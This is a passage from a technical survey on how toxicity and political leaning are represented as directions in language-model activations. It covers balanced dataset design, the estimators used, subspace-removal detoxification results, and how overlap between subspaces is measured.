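The true cosine is 0, so the whole overlap comes from the choice of texts. Because of this overlap, removing the estimated toxicity direction from the activation of a political insult would also reduce the text's coordinate along *b* from 1 to 0.52. Removing the true direction would leave it at 1.

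Cao and colleagues' figures for election posts on X imply that about 91% of toxic posts took a political side, compared with 62% of the others. With this imbalance, the same calculation gives a cosine of about 0.43 between the estimated directions for toxicity and for taking a side, even if the model represents the two at right angles and equally strongly.

With 25 texts of each kind, half of the toxic texts and half of the civil ones are political. The *b* terms then cancel in the toxicity difference, the *a* terms cancel in the political difference, and the cosine is 0. The four groups can differ in size as long as political texts make up the same share of the toxic and the civil texts. A researcher with an unbalanced collection can compute the toxicity difference separately for political and non-political texts and average the two. But equal groups are safer, because a small group gives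 a noisy average.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) shows a similar effect in a language model. The researchers built steering vectors for ten concepts from two datasets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its data from a single group of topics. With the skewed data, one vector based on averages had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its score on a steering benchmark fell from 0.565 to 0.306. A vector with the topic direction removed scored 0.583, so the unwanted topic seems to explain the loss.

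Image generation offers a simpler example. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an "age" vector made from prompts in which the young people were mostly women and the old people mostly men. Adding the vector changed a person's gender as well as their age. Part of the remedy was to write balanced pairs of prompts.

Researchers can instead make the directions less similar after estimating them. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found that image classifiers had similar directions for "beard" and "necktie", which often appear together in photographs of men. They added a penalty that pushed the directions towards right angles, and the directions still detected their concepts almost as well. The penalty may be useful for steering, but it can't show whether a model separates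 toxicity from politics, because it would produce a right angle either way. The source of the original overlap is also unclear, because the classifiers had trained on the same collection of photographs and could have learned to mix the two concepts themselves.

### The four groups of texts

A *crossed design* includes every combination of the two labels in equal numbers. The hypothetical sentences below are about an invented person, Dana Reed.

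| | Political | Non-political |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Only an idiot would vote for Dana Reed's tax plan. | Only an idiot would follow Dana Reed's bread recipe. |
| Civil | Only an optimist would vote for Dana Reed's tax plan. | Only an optimist would follow Dana Reed's bread recipe. |

All four sentences have about the same length and structure, name the same person and express doubt about something. This matching matters because any other difference between the groups can enter the estimated direction. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that contrasting sets of prompts often differ in length, syntax, wording and format, so a vector may encode those differences instead of the intended concept. For example, if the toxic texts are short tweets and the civil ones are newspaper paragraphs, the "toxicity" direction will partly separate tweets from newspaper writing.

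If politicians' names appear only in the political texts, the political direction may mostly detect those names. Some names can appear in both groups. Imran Khan, for example, could be in a sentence about an election or one about a cricket match. Invented names, like Dana Reed, avoid the problem but make the texts less like real political discussion.

Swearing should also be about equally common in toxic and civil texts. "That was a damn good speech" is civil, while "I'm amazed she can tie her own shoes" is an insult with no rude words. Habibi and colleagues note that swear words often cause false alarms in toxicity classifiers, so a researcher who chooses texts by classifier score could find a direction for swearing instead of toxicity. The civil texts should include harsh criticism too, or the toxicity direction could partly represent negative sentiment.

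The model's expected answer can also be a hidden difference between sets of texts. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors made by comparing a model's successes and failures at spotting contradictions. The model nearly always succeeded by answering "contradiction" and failed by answering "entailment", so the vector captured the model's preference between the two answers. If a chat model tends to refuse when it sees abuse, refusal could enter a toxicity direction in the same way. Presenting every text as a passage to read, not as a request, would help prevent this.

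Civil political text is easier to find than one might expect from the toxicity figures. Rajadesingan and colleagues estimate that about half of Reddit's political comments are in subreddits where less than a quarter of the discussion is political, and these comments tend to be calmer. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (2025) found that people can discuss controversial issues respectfully, although posts in political subreddits attracted more toxic replies on average. Sports and gaming forums are obvious sources of toxic non-political text.

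Another option is to rewrite toxic texts. Habibi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase toxic political tweets in civil language, which reduced their average toxicity score from 0.71 to 0.26 and kept the content similar. This gives closely matched pairs, but the civil texts are all machine-written and the toxic ones all human-written. A researcher could address this by having the model paraphrase the toxic texts too, without making them civil. The rewrites can also soften the criticism. One tweet that called members of the Mexican government "pigs" became a complaint about their "poor choices", which is less negative as well as less abusive.

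In sets like the one in the table, the toxic and civil sentences differ by one word, so a direction estimated from many copies of this pattern might detect only the word "idiot". The collection needs many sentence patterns and many kinds of insult, and the researcher should test the direction on insults not used to estimate it.

### Separate texts for estimating, training and testing

The researcher should divide the texts into three parts: one for estimating the concept subspaces, one for training probes and one for testing them. Activations have so many entries that a method fitted to only a few hundred texts can easily pick up accidental patterns in them, and testing a probe on the same texts would inflate its accuracy. All four versions of a matched sentence should go into the same part, since otherwise the probe could be trained and tested on nearly identical wording.

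Each topic should also appear in only one of the three parts of the data. For example, the researcher might estimate the subspaces from texts about taxes, health care, cooking and films, train the probes on texts about schools and gardening, and test them on texts about immigration and football. If immigration appeared in all three parts, a probe could do well by learning words such as "border" without learning anything about politics in general.

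A subspace estimated from a few political issues may miss much of how a model represents people's positions on others. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) used tweets for and against five political targets, and estimated a 20-dimensional subspace from four targets at a time. On average, that subspace contained between 30% and 74% of the squared length of the mean difference for the fifth target, depending on the model. The corresponding range for positive and negative reviews, with one kind of review held out at a time, was 43% to 96%. Every model had a lower figure for the political tweets than for the reviews.

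### Left against right, or political against neutral

The political direction also depends on which texts the researcher compares. Suppose a right-leaning text has the activation *b* + *c* and a left-leaning one has *b* − *c*, where *b* represents political topic and *c* represents leaning. Subtracting the left average from the right average gives 2*c*, because both groups are political and *b* cancels. This comparison can therefore test whether toxicity overlaps with leaning, but not whether it overlaps with politics in general.

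The mean difference between political and non-political texts includes *b*, but it also includes some of *c* if one leaning is more common. In the election posts that Cao and colleagues labelled, 49.7% leaned right, 17.1% leaned left and the rest had no clear leaning. If those posts formed the political group, the mean difference would be about *b* + 0.33*c*. Using equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning texts would remove the *c* term.

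A "neutral" text can be political without taking a side, like a notice of a Senate vote, or not political at all, like a bread recipe. Comparing partisan posts with Senate notices isolates side-taking, while comparing them with recipes mixes side-taking with political topic. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote two opposing and two neutral sentences for each of 24 policy topics, so that the topic stayed the same when they changed the comparison. They found that the choice of comparison affected which directions were useful.

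Left- and right-leaning texts can differ in toxicity because their writers were addressing different audiences. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F*** You Biden*, measured toxicity in posts and replies on X during the 2024 election. Republican and Democratic posts had almost the same median scores, 0.144 and 0.129. Replies to the other party were more toxic than replies within a party. For replies to Republican posts, the median was 0.263 for Democrats and 0.164 for Republicans. For replies to Democratic posts, it was 0.237 for Republicans and 0.156 for Democrats. If a researcher took left-leaning texts from arguments with Republicans and right-leaning texts from conversations among Republicans, the left would look more toxic only because its members were talking to opponents.

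Political versus non-political text seems the better main contrast for testing whether a model separates toxicity from politics in general. A useful collection has six groups: toxic and civil texts that are left-leaning, right-leaning or non-political. It should include twice as many non-political texts as texts from either side, so that half the collection is political. The researcher can then estimate both topic and leaning from the same collection, with toxicity balanced in each comparison.

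### Errors and biases in the labels

Balancing the groups only works if the labels are accurate, and people often disagree about what is toxic and what is political. Rajadesingan and colleagues gave raters a definition of "political" that covered parties, politicians, national issues and neighbourhood affairs. Three people rated each of 10,000 comments, and their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. All three called 10.8% of the comments political, and they split on 22.3%. A researcher could use only the unanimous comments, but the result would apply only to obvious cases.

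Toxicity labels can also contain social and political bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect, so part of the problem was in how people rated the tweets. In a later study, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to find anti-Black language toxic and more likely to find African American English toxic. Since Black Americans mostly vote Democratic, labels like these could connect toxicity to dialect and, through dialect, to political leaning.

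Automatic labels have other weaknesses. Tufa and colleagues found that Perspective detected only 8% of the comments that native speakers had marked as toxic. Their definition of toxicity, which included propaganda, and their high threshold of 0.75 may explain part of the gap. Perspective will also stop working after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so new studies will need another source of labels.

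Some labelling errors distort the cosine less than an unbalanced sample does. Suppose the four groups look equal in size, but 20% of the texts in the toxic political group are really civil. In the model above, political texts are then slightly less toxic than non-political ones, and the political difference becomes *b* − 0.10*a*. The toxicity difference still points along *a*, so the cosine is about −0.10, much smaller in magnitude than the 0.70 from the unbalanced sample. The effect of errors linked to a third property, such as dialect, is harder to predict because they can change both directions. Having raters with different political views check a sample from each group by hand would help to find both kinds of error.

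### What balanced texts cannot fix

Some words used as insults, such as "fascist" and "commie", are political in themselves. They make little sense in a complaint about a bread recipe, so the toxic non-political group can't contain matching sentences. Habibi and colleagues similarly found that rewriting preserved much less content when toxic language was part of a topic's core vocabulary. Using only general insults, such as "idiot", would leave out some of the abuse that matters most in political arguments, so it seems better to use general insults for the main comparison and test political insults separately.

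A model may also have the extra component for political abuse suggested earlier. Suppose toxic political texts have the activation *a* + *b* + *c*, where *c* now stands for this extra component, and *a*, *b* and *c* have length one and are at right angles to each other. With four equal groups, the toxicity difference is *a* + 0.5*c* and the political difference is *b* + 0.5*c*, so their cosine is 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. This overlap remains after balancing because it comes from how the model represents political abuse.

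The four averages give this component as the difference between toxic and civil political texts minus the difference between toxic and civil non-political texts. In the example, this is (*a* + *c*) − *a* = *c*. If the result is close to zero on new topics, the model probably simply adds toxicity and politics together. If it is large, the model may represent political abuse separately, or the two toxic groups may contain different kinds of insult. Repeating the calculation with only general insults would help tell these explanations apart.

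## Estimating the directions a concept occupies

With balanced texts, a researcher can run a model on each text, record the activations and look for the directions that encode each label. Three common estimators are the difference of means, the weights of a linear probe, and the singular value decomposition of paired differences. They can give different directions for the same concept, and so different overlaps. The next two sections discuss other methods, such as LEACE and conceptors.

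### Difference of means

The simplest estimate is the mean difference used in the previous section:

*d* = (mean of *h* over toxic texts) − (mean of *h* over civil texts).

Dividing *d* by its length gives the direction. Two groups of texts yield one direction. Three groups, such as left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political texts, yield two, which span a plane.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, applied this method to political leaning. They had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines, ran eight open models on the statements, and subtracted the average activation for right-leaning statements from the average for left-leaning ones. They classified a new statement as left-leaning if its activation had a positive dot product with this vector. At the best layer, this rule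 was right 92% of the time in Llama3-8B and 75% in Llama3-1B.

The lower figure may reflect the rule's threshold of zero rather than a poor direction. Suppose left-leaning statements average 5 along the vector and right-leaning ones average 3. Nearly every dot product is positive, so the rule labels almost everything left-leaning, although a threshold of 4 would separate the two groups well.

### The weights of a linear probe

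A probe learns the direction and the threshold together. The usual version, logistic regression, estimates the probability that a text is toxic as

1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *s*))),

where *w* is a vector of weights and the constant *s* sets the threshold. Training adjusts both until the probabilities fit the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights, and *w* divided by its length is the estimated direction. On the statements that Hu and colleagues used, probes were right 96% of the time in Llama3-8B and 93% in Llama3-1B. Some of their advantage over the difference of means may come from the threshold.

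In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity probe on GPT-2 medium, an early 24-layer model. They used 561,808 online comments, and the probe correctly classified 94% of the held-out ones. This accuracy is hard to judge without knowing what share of the comments were toxic. If 90% were civil, a probe that always answered "civil" would score 90%.

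A probe's weights point in the direction that best separates the labels, which may not be the direction the model adds when a concept is present. In the tilted example from the first section, an apolitical insult is at (1, 0), a calm political remark at (0.6, 0.8) and a political insult at (1.6, 0.8). If we add a calm, non-political text at (0, 0) and use equal numbers of all four, the mean differences are (1, 0) for toxicity and (0.6, 0.8) for politics, with a cosine of 0.6. But the best toxicity probe points along (0.8, −0.6), which gives both insults a score of 0.8 and both calm texts a score of 0. The best political probe points along (0, 1), so the cosine between the two probes is −0.6.

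A researcher who used the probe for toxicity and the mean difference for politics would get a cosine of exactly 0, whatever the angle between the two concepts in the model. The output of a good toxicity probe doesn't change with political content, so the probe's weights are at right angles to the political mean difference. Any comparison of toxicity with politics should therefore use the same estimator for both.

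The two estimates also have different effects when a researcher removes them. Removing (1, 0) from the four texts eliminates all information about toxicity, because each insult then has the same coordinates as its calm counterpart. Removing the probe direction leaves a gap of 0.6 between the average toxic text and the average civil one, so a new probe could still partly detect toxicity.

### Singular value decomposition of paired differences

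A single direction may describe a concept badly if the concept takes several forms. Suppose 50 matched pairs contrast an insult with a civil sentence and differ by (3, 0), and another 50 contrast a threat with a civil sentence and differ by (0, 2). The mean difference is (1.5, 1), which lies between the two. Removing the component along this mean direction would leave 55% of the length of each insult difference and 83% of the length of each threat difference.

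Singular value decomposition (SVD) can recover both forms. It first finds the direction *v*₁ that has the largest sum of squared dot products with the paired differences. It then finds the direction at right angles to *v*₁ that has the largest such sum, and so on. In the example, the first direction is (1, 0), with a sum of 450, and the second is (0, 1), with a sum of 200. The square roots of these sums are the singular values, which measure how much each direction contributes.

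Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, built a toxicity method called ProFS on this idea. They subtracted the civil activation from the toxic one in each pair and stacked the differences as the rows of a matrix *T*₀. The average civil activation, *μ*, mostly reflected common words and punctuation, so they removed its direction from every row:

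*T* = *T*₀(*I* − *μμ*ᵀ/‖*μ*‖²).

They then decomposed the result as *T* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ and kept the first *k* columns of *V* as the toxic directions. The matrix *P* = *v*₁*v*₁ᵀ + … + *v*ₖ*v*ₖᵀ projects onto the subspace they span. Each layer adds its neuron outputs to the residual stream through weights *W*. Finally, they replaced *W* with (*I* − *P*)*W*, so that the neurons could no longer add anything in the toxic directions.

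SVD doesn't depend on which text in a pair is labelled toxic, because reversing a difference leaves its squared dot products unchanged. This makes it robust to labelling mistakes. ProFS cut GPT-2's toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8% with correct labels, and to 28.2% with the labels swapped in half the pairs.

The same property can add politics to a toxicity subspace. Suppose the toxic text is more political than its civil partner in half the pairs and less political in the other half, so that the differences are *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, where *a* is toxicity and *b* is politics. Politics cancels out of the mean difference, but SVD finds *a* and *b* equally strong. This estimator therefore needs the two texts in each pair to match in topic, in addition to balanced groups. The paired texts that Uppaal and colleagues used often didn't match. In one pair, the civil text is about an advertisement featuring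 Donald Trump Jr., and the toxic text is about one featuring the rapper Snoop Dogg.

Some studies use principal component analysis (PCA), which is SVD after subtracting the average row. Subtracting the average can remove the contrast the researcher wants. In the example of insults and threats, it turns the differences into (1.5, −1) and (−1.5, 1), so the first component separates insults from threats rather than toxic from civil text. Hu and colleagues also tested the first principal component of their paired differences, which identified political leaning with 84% accuracy in Llama3-8B but only 53% in Llama3-1B. They attribute such results to the method's lack of labels. Centring and the fixed threshold of zero might also have contributed.

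### Layer, token position and rank

In the models that Hu and colleagues studied, left-leaning and right-leaning statements were almost indistinguishable in the early layers but clearly separated from the middle layers onwards. A direction from an early layer may therefore reflect wording more than politics. To choose a layer, a researcher can compare probe accuracy across layers on texts not used in the final test. Measuring overlap requires toxicity and political directions from the same layer, and ideally the measurement is repeated at several layers in case the overlap differs between them.

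The choice of layers matters even more for editing. The reduction reported above came from applying ProFS to layers 15–24 of GPT-2. When Uppaal and colleagues applied it to layers 1–10 instead, toxicity rose from 48.0% to 74.6%.

What a direction represents depends partly on which tokens are used to estimate it. Hu and colleagues used the last token of each statement, whose activation can draw on everything before it but also reflects the model's prediction of what comes next. Lee and colleagues averaged over all tokens in a comment. An average is less sensitive to how a text ends, but it dilutes the effect of a single insult in a long paragraph.

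*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used only the positions where a model was about to write a toxic word. The researchers let the model continue 2,000 prompts and marked a word as toxic if deleting it lowered a classifier's toxicity score enough. At each such position, they computed which small change to the last layer's activation would most increase the probability of the toxic word, then applied SVD to these changes. Because the model chooses its next word directly from the last layer's activation, the resulting subspace mainly concerns producing toxic words. It may differ from the subspace that represents toxicity in text the model is reading.

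The last choice is the rank, *k*, the number of directions to keep. A common method is to plot the singular values from largest to smallest and look for an "elbow" where they level off, but people often disagree about where it is. Uppaal and colleagues used a statistical method called ScreeNot, which mostly gave estimates of two or three directions per layer, and then tested nearby values. They chose two directions for GPT-2 and ten for each of four larger models.

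Keeping even one direction too many can change whether toxicity and politics appear to overlap. In GPT-2, the first two directions that Uppaal and colleagues found corresponded to swear words and insults. The third corresponded to words such as "disclaimer", "Opinion" and "Statement", and the fourth to "nation", "globalization" and "empire". They interpret these two as general topics such as news and politics. With a different sample of texts, the fourth direction corresponded to words such as "ideologies" and "democracies". A researcher who kept four directions would have a "toxicity subspace" that included something close to politics, and would then find an overlap between the two concepts. The third and fourth directions may have appeared because the texts within each pair differed in topic.

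### Checking that the subspace is stable

An estimated subspace should stay roughly the same when the researcher uses different texts. A simple check is to split the texts into two halves, estimate a subspace from each and compare the projection matrices, *P*₁ and *P*₂:

similarity = ‖*P*₁*P*₂‖ / ‖*P*₂‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the subspaces have the same rank, the result is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are orthogonal. Two random planes in GPT-2's 1,024 dimensions would typically score about 0.04. Uppaal and colleagues used this measure to compare a subspace estimated from 500 pairs with one from another 500 pairs and one from only 50. Both comparisons gave very high similarity.

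Comparisons should use whole subspaces rather than individual vectors, because when two singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the texts can rotate *v*₁ and *v*₂ within their shared plane without moving the plane. Weak directions are also harder to estimate than strong ones. A theorem that Uppaal and colleagues cite limits the error in the estimated subspace to a multiple of the noise divided by the *k*th singular value, so the bound gets looser as *k* increases. The number of texts also matters. Toxicity after the edit fell from 40.7% with 5 pairs to 30.6% with 50 and 26.8% with 500, but barely changed when the number doubled to 1,000.

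Resampling detects noise but not bias, because if every sample has the same link between toxicity and politics, every estimate will contain the same political component and the similarity between estimates will be close to 1. Resampling whole topics would be more informative, for example by estimating toxicity once from texts about taxes and cooking and again from texts about health care and films. A researcher could also replace one source of toxic text with another. Lee and colleagues generated their toxic texts with GPT-2 itself while the toxicity probe steered it, and Uppaal and colleagues reused those texts. Any flaw in that probe could carry over into all of them.

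### Toxicity: from single vectors to a shared subspace

In 2024, Lee and colleagues looked for toxicity in GPT-2's individual neurons. Each neuron adds a vector to the residual stream, and from these roughly 98,000 vectors they selected the 128 closest to the direction of their toxicity probe. One vector made swear words more likely, another sexual terms, and another words such as "delusional" and "hypocritical", which are as common in political arguments as in personal ones. The researchers then applied SVD to the 128 vectors to find the main directions among them.

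Subtracting a multiple of the probe direction from the last layer's activations cut the average toxicity score of GPT-2's output from 0.453 to 0.245 on prompts chosen to provoke abuse. Perplexity, where higher is worse, rose from 21.7 to 23.6. Subtracting the best-matching neuron's vector instead cut the toxicity score to 0.305, and subtracting the first SVD direction cut it to 0.268.

Lee and colleagues also trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred texts more likely than rejected ones. Toxicity fell to 0.208, yet the 128 vectors barely changed. Small changes throughout the network reduced how strongly the toxic neurons fired. A model can therefore produce less toxic text while keeping its toxic directions.

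ProFS replaced single vectors with a subspace for each layer. Its main advance was separating toxicity from the average activation. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped that step, toxicity fell to 9.9%, compared with 26.8% for the full method, but perplexity rose from 29.7 to 94.9 and the output became nonsense. With the step, perplexity rose only to 32.5.

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GloSS over Toxicity*, argued that both approaches were incomplete and that individual vectors were too narrow. In a 2026 follow-up, *Projecting Out the Malice*, the same team switched off the 500 most toxic vectors in each of two models. Toxicity scores fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in a small Qwen model, apparently because the remaining neurons could still combine to produce abuse. Some "non-toxic" vectors also promoted swear words when their neurons had negative activations, which reverse the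 vector's direction.

The team had a different problem when they estimated a subspace for each layer. With one direction per layer, the middle layers' directions mostly corresponded to toxic words, but those from the first and last layers often corresponded to punctuation or unrelated words. So the team pooled candidate directions from all the layers, scored each by how many of its top words appeared on a list of bad words, and kept the highest scorers. They used PCA to reduce these to a single "global" subspace, then removed this subspace from the weights of most layers.

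Their evidence that layers share toxic directions is mixed. Toxic directions from neighbouring layers, such as layers 20 and 21 of the Qwen model, had cosines close to 1, which is good evidence of sharing. Other layers had toxic directions with lower cosines, which suggests that there are several distinct ones. A further test added 100 times a middle-layer direction to the average activation at the first and last layers, and swear words became the top words there too. This is weaker evidence because such a large addition can outweigh the original activation, so the test may show only that the direction itself corresponds to swear words.

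The table gives examples of what each study removed and what happened. All the prompts came from the same collection, but the scores aren't directly comparable across studies because the researchers used different classifiers and scored outputs of different lengths.

| Study | Model | What the researchers removed | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | A multiple of the probe direction, at the last layer | 0.453 → 0.245 | 21.7 → 23.6 |
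| Uppaal and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | Two directions per layer | 0.480 → 0.268 | 29.7 → 32.5 |
| Duan and colleagues (2025) | GPT-2 medium | Four global directions | 0.480 → 0.208 | 29.7 → 32.3 |
| Duan and colleagues (2025) | Mistral-7B | 45 global directions | 0.425 → 0.271 | 7.5 → 8.0 |
| Duan and colleagues (2026) | Llama-3.1-8B | A global subspace | 0.427 → 0.245 | 9.7 → 11.2 |
| Duan and colleagues (2026) | Qwen3-14B | A global subspace | 0.469 → 0.214 | 9.7 → 10.1 |
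| Singh and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Half of the activation's component in the subspace, at the last layer | 0.504 → 0.314 | 7.7 → 9.2 |

Perplexity doesn't capture all the damage that removal does. In the 2026 study, the similarity between Qwen3-14B's text about a subject and the Wikipedia article on it fell from 0.486 to 0.378, even though perplexity hardly changed. Early layers were especially sensitive to removal. In the 2025 study, removing the subspace from layer 2 of Mistral-7B onwards raised perplexity to 231.7, while starting at layer 3 gave 9.7.

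Singh and colleagues' method barely changed toxicity in GPT-2 medium, from 54.3% to 53.9%. But it lowered toxicity in larger models that ProFS had already edited, from 34.8% to 29.7% in Mistral-7B and from 42.3% to 34.0% in GPT-J. They conclude that ProFS leaves some toxic components behind. These need not be new directions, because ProFS edits only some of the weights, and other parts of the model, such as attention, could still write into the subspace it targets.

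### Political directions

Researchers studying political leaning have to consider whether "left" and "right" form a single concept, a question that matters less for toxicity. Hu and colleagues divided political leaning into four dimensions: economic (equality or markets), diplomatic (a global or a national outlook), civil (liberty or authority) and social (progress or tradition). They estimated a separate direction for each dimension at every layer, then measured the cosines between these directions.

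At layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the principal component for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a cosine of 0.85 with the one for civil authority, a right-wing position. At layer 28, the cosine was −0.17. Hu and colleagues interpret this as the model gradually separating concepts that it had confounded. Part of the change might come from the estimator. A principal component has no natural sign, so the researcher has to choose which end is "left". This is hard in early layers, where the model represents left-leaning and right-leaning statements almost identically. If one sign were wrong, the 0.85 would be a link between equality and liberty, which are both left-wing positions in this scheme. A wrong sign wouldn't explain why the cosine's magnitude fell from 0.85 to 0.17, but the early directions could be similar because they capture a shared feature of the writing.

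Other confounds make political sense. At layer 20, right-wing statements about markets mixed with left-wing statements about civil liberty, a combination of views that libertarians hold. Hu and colleagues also trained a probe on left and right without separating the dimensions. It did well on statements like those in its training data but worse than the separate probes on statements from a political quiz and a media-bias survey. A single left–right direction seems to miss distinctions that matter on new material.

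*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) used a much larger collection of real text, 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. A probe at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separated the two parties' tweets with an AUC of 0.935. AUC is the chance that a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, Democratic tweets scored −0.086 and Republican tweets scored 0.080.

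Tam then scored 84 prompts on the same direction, including some with no obvious politics, such as the start of a sentence about the best way to cook a steak. The average was 0.169, about twice the average for Republican tweets, and nearly every prompt scored above zero. Yet the model's answers to the political prompts were balanced. Tam broke down the average score with a sparse autoencoder and found that 68% of it was the same for every prompt. The zero point between Republican and Democratic tweets is therefore not neutral for other kinds of text, and a positive score doesn't by itself show that the model represents a text as Republican.

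The direction may also contain more than party. One of the strongest features behind it responded to attacks on President Biden, and the 30 tweets that activated it most all pointed in the Republican direction. The party out of power has more reason to attack the president, so tweets collected during another presidency might link hostility to the other party. A partisan direction estimated from tweets would then be a poor choice for measuring overlap with toxicity, unless the researcher first balanced the tweets' tone. Another feature, whose top tweets were about social justice, also responded in the base model (the version before training to follow instructions) to prompts about healthy breakfasts and buying a car.

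Some researchers have also steered models with such directions to test whether the models use them. Hu and colleagues added their vectors to layers 15–25 of Mistral-7B and asked it about inherited wealth. The economic-left vector moved the answer towards the harms of inheritance and the economic-right vector towards a defence of it, although strong steering made the text less coherent. When they asked about taxing the rich, steering to the right made the middle layers favour the word "negative", but the last two layers switched to a word that suggested the question was subjective. These individual examples show that steering can work, but not how reliably.

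Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested ideology in attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. Zhang gave each model the name of a member of Congress and the start of a sentence reporting what that person had said, then recorded every head's activation before the statement began. A separate probe for each head predicted the politician's score on DW-NOMINATE, a liberal–conservative scale based on voting records. Because the scores are numbers and not categories, Zhang used ridge regression, which chooses the weights *θ* that minimise

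Σ(*y* − *θ* · *x*)² + *λ*‖*θ*‖².

Here *x* is a head's activation, *y* is the politician's score, and the last term discourages large weights. That term matters because Congress has only a few hundred members and a head's activation can have 128 entries.

Zhang then shifted the activations of the heads that best predicted ideology, which changed how the models rated bias in political statements and their neutral rewrites of those statements. The effects on simulated voting were lopsided, which Zhang links to the models' safety training. The results suggest that directions learned from politicians' names also influence how models process political text. But each head has its own direction, so shifting many heads at once doesn't show that ideology has a single direction in the residual stream.

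### How many directions are enough

These studies suggest that a linear probe can usually read toxicity or political leaning well, and that a few directions out of thousands are enough to change either in a model's output. In the 2025 study by Duan and colleagues, the toxic subspace took up between 0.1% and 1.1% of the dimensions. The researchers kept as many directions as they needed to reach a chosen share of the variation, so the subspace's exact size depends on that choice, and it would be a mistake to call toxicity "45-dimensional" in Mistral-7B.

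One direction is often too few to represent a concept. Removing several toxic directions worked better than removing single neurons' vectors, and separate political dimensions transferred better than one left–right axis. In a study covered later, a single toxicity axis reached an AUC of only 0.59, barely better than guessing.

A concept that needs several directions may be a single feature or a combination of simpler ones. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if, after a suitable change of axes, its two parts vary independently or never occur together, and irreducible otherwise. Their main example of an irreducible feature is the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier. Neither coordinate of a point on a circle means much alone, because knowing one restricts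 the other to at most two values. The researchers found that models use such circles to answer questions like which day comes two days after Monday, and that moving an activation around the circle changed the answer.

Toxicity is probably more like a collection of simpler features. Its directions seem to correspond to swearing, insults and sexual content, which can each occur without the others. If so, the model separately represents several things that people call "toxic", and each could overlap with political content to a different degree. For example, insults might overlap with it while sexual terms don't, and an average over the whole subspace would hide the difference. The same could be true of the four political dimensions.

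### Why removing a subspace doesn't show what it contains

If removing a subspace reduces toxicity, the subspace must have contained something the model used to produce toxic text, but it may have contained other things as well. Suppose toxicity and politics have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a researcher wrongly estimates the toxicity subspace as the whole plane. Removing the plane from (3, 1) leaves (0, 0), while removing only the toxicity direction leaves (0, 1). The toxicity reading falls to zero in both cases, so the researcher can't tell from it whether the politics component was also removed.

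As a control, Duan and colleagues removed random subspaces of the same size as their estimated toxicity subspace. Toxicity hardly changed, so the estimated subspace is more closely related to toxicity than a random one is. But the control can't rule out that the estimated subspace also has a political component. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, 45 random directions contain on average only about 1% of the squared length of any given direction. Removing them would therefore leave political content almost untouched, even if removing the estimated toxicity subspace erased most of it.

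The words associated with these subspaces suggest that they contain more than toxicity. Alongside swear words, the top words for one direction in GPT-2 included "really" and "kinda", which are informal but not abusive. The civil texts came from Wikipedia prompts, so the contrast could partly be between formal and casual writing. One direction in GPT-J corresponded to "males" and "Females" as well as sexual terms, and removing it might affect how the model discusses gender. Selecting directions with a list of bad words also favours swearing over politely worded abuse, so the subspace could miss some toxicity.

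## Measuring the overlap between two subspaces

After estimating a toxicity subspace and a political subspace at the same layer, a researcher can measure how much they overlap. If both subspaces are lines, one angle is enough. Comparing two planes takes more than one angle, because they can share one direction and be at right angles in another.

### Principal angles and the overlap score

The first *principal angle* is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle when each subspace is limited to directions perpendicular to the one already chosen from it. Repeating this gives two principal angles for a pair of planes and twenty for a pair of 20-dimensional subspaces.

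To compute them, let the columns of a matrix *A* be perpendicular directions of length one that span the toxicity subspace, and let *B* be the same for politics. The entries of *AᵀB* are the dot products of every toxicity direction with every political one. The singular values of this matrix are the cosines of the principal angles, and the *subspace overlap* is the average of their squares:

overlap = (cos²*θ*₁ + … + cos²*θ*ₖ) / *k* = ‖*AᵀB*‖² / *k*.

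*k* is the number of directions in each subspace, and ‖ ‖² is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squared entries. For any matrix, this sum equals the sum of the squared singular values, so a researcher can compute the score without finding the angles. The score is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones.

Suppose *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃ and *e*₄ are perpendicular unit vectors. The toxicity subspace *A* is spanned by *e*₁ and *e*₂, and the political subspace *B* by 0.6*e*₁ + 0.8*e*₃ and *e*₄. Of the four dot products between *A*'s vectors and *B*'s, one is 0.6 and the others are 0. The overlap is therefore 0.6²/2 = 0.18, and the principal angles are about 53° and 90°.

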